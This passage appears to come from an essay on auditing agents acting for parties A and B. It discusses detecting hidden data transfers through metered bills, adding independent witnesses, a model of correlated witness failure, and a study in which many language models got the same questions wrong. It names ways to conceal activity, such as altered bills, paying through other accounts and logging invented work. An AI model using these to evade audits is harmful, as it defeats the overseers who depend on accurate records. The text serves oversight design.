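This method works poorly for information. If A's agent emails a confidential file to B, A still has the file, so no count will reveal the transfer. Bills from metered services are a partial substitute. A model provider that charges by the token has to count the tokens, and a cloud company may count the data that leaves A's network. If the bill shows much more use than A's log accounts for, the log is missing some activity. To hide the discrepancy, A would have to get the provider to change the bill, pay for the extra use through another account, or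 log invented work to explain it.

### More independent witnesses

Each additional witness is another party that A and B must recruit, deceive or avoid. Suppose a witness has a 10% chance of going along with a falsehood. If witnesses fail independently, the chance that three of them all fail is 0.1%. But a common owner, a shared supplier or similar software can make them all fail at once. If the chance of such a common failure is $c$, and each of $n$ witnesses otherwise fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is

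$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

With $p$ at 10% and $c$ at 2%, one witness fails 11.8% of the time, three all fail 2.1% of the time, and ten all fail 2.0% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why adding witnesses soon stops helping if the witnesses share a weakness.

Language models, for example, can make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had failed half the questions independently, the expected number would have been practically zero. On one of the 160 questions, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 of them did. Some questions are harder than others, and a few may have had a wrong answer key, but an auditor who relied on a vote would have had no warning in any of these seven cases.

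An auditor will usually learn more from a witness that works differently than from another of the same kind. If two models have read "60 motors" from the order, a carrier's scale could show that the shipment had the weight of 120 motors. To hide the difference, A and B would have to falsify the weight or split the delivery between carriers.
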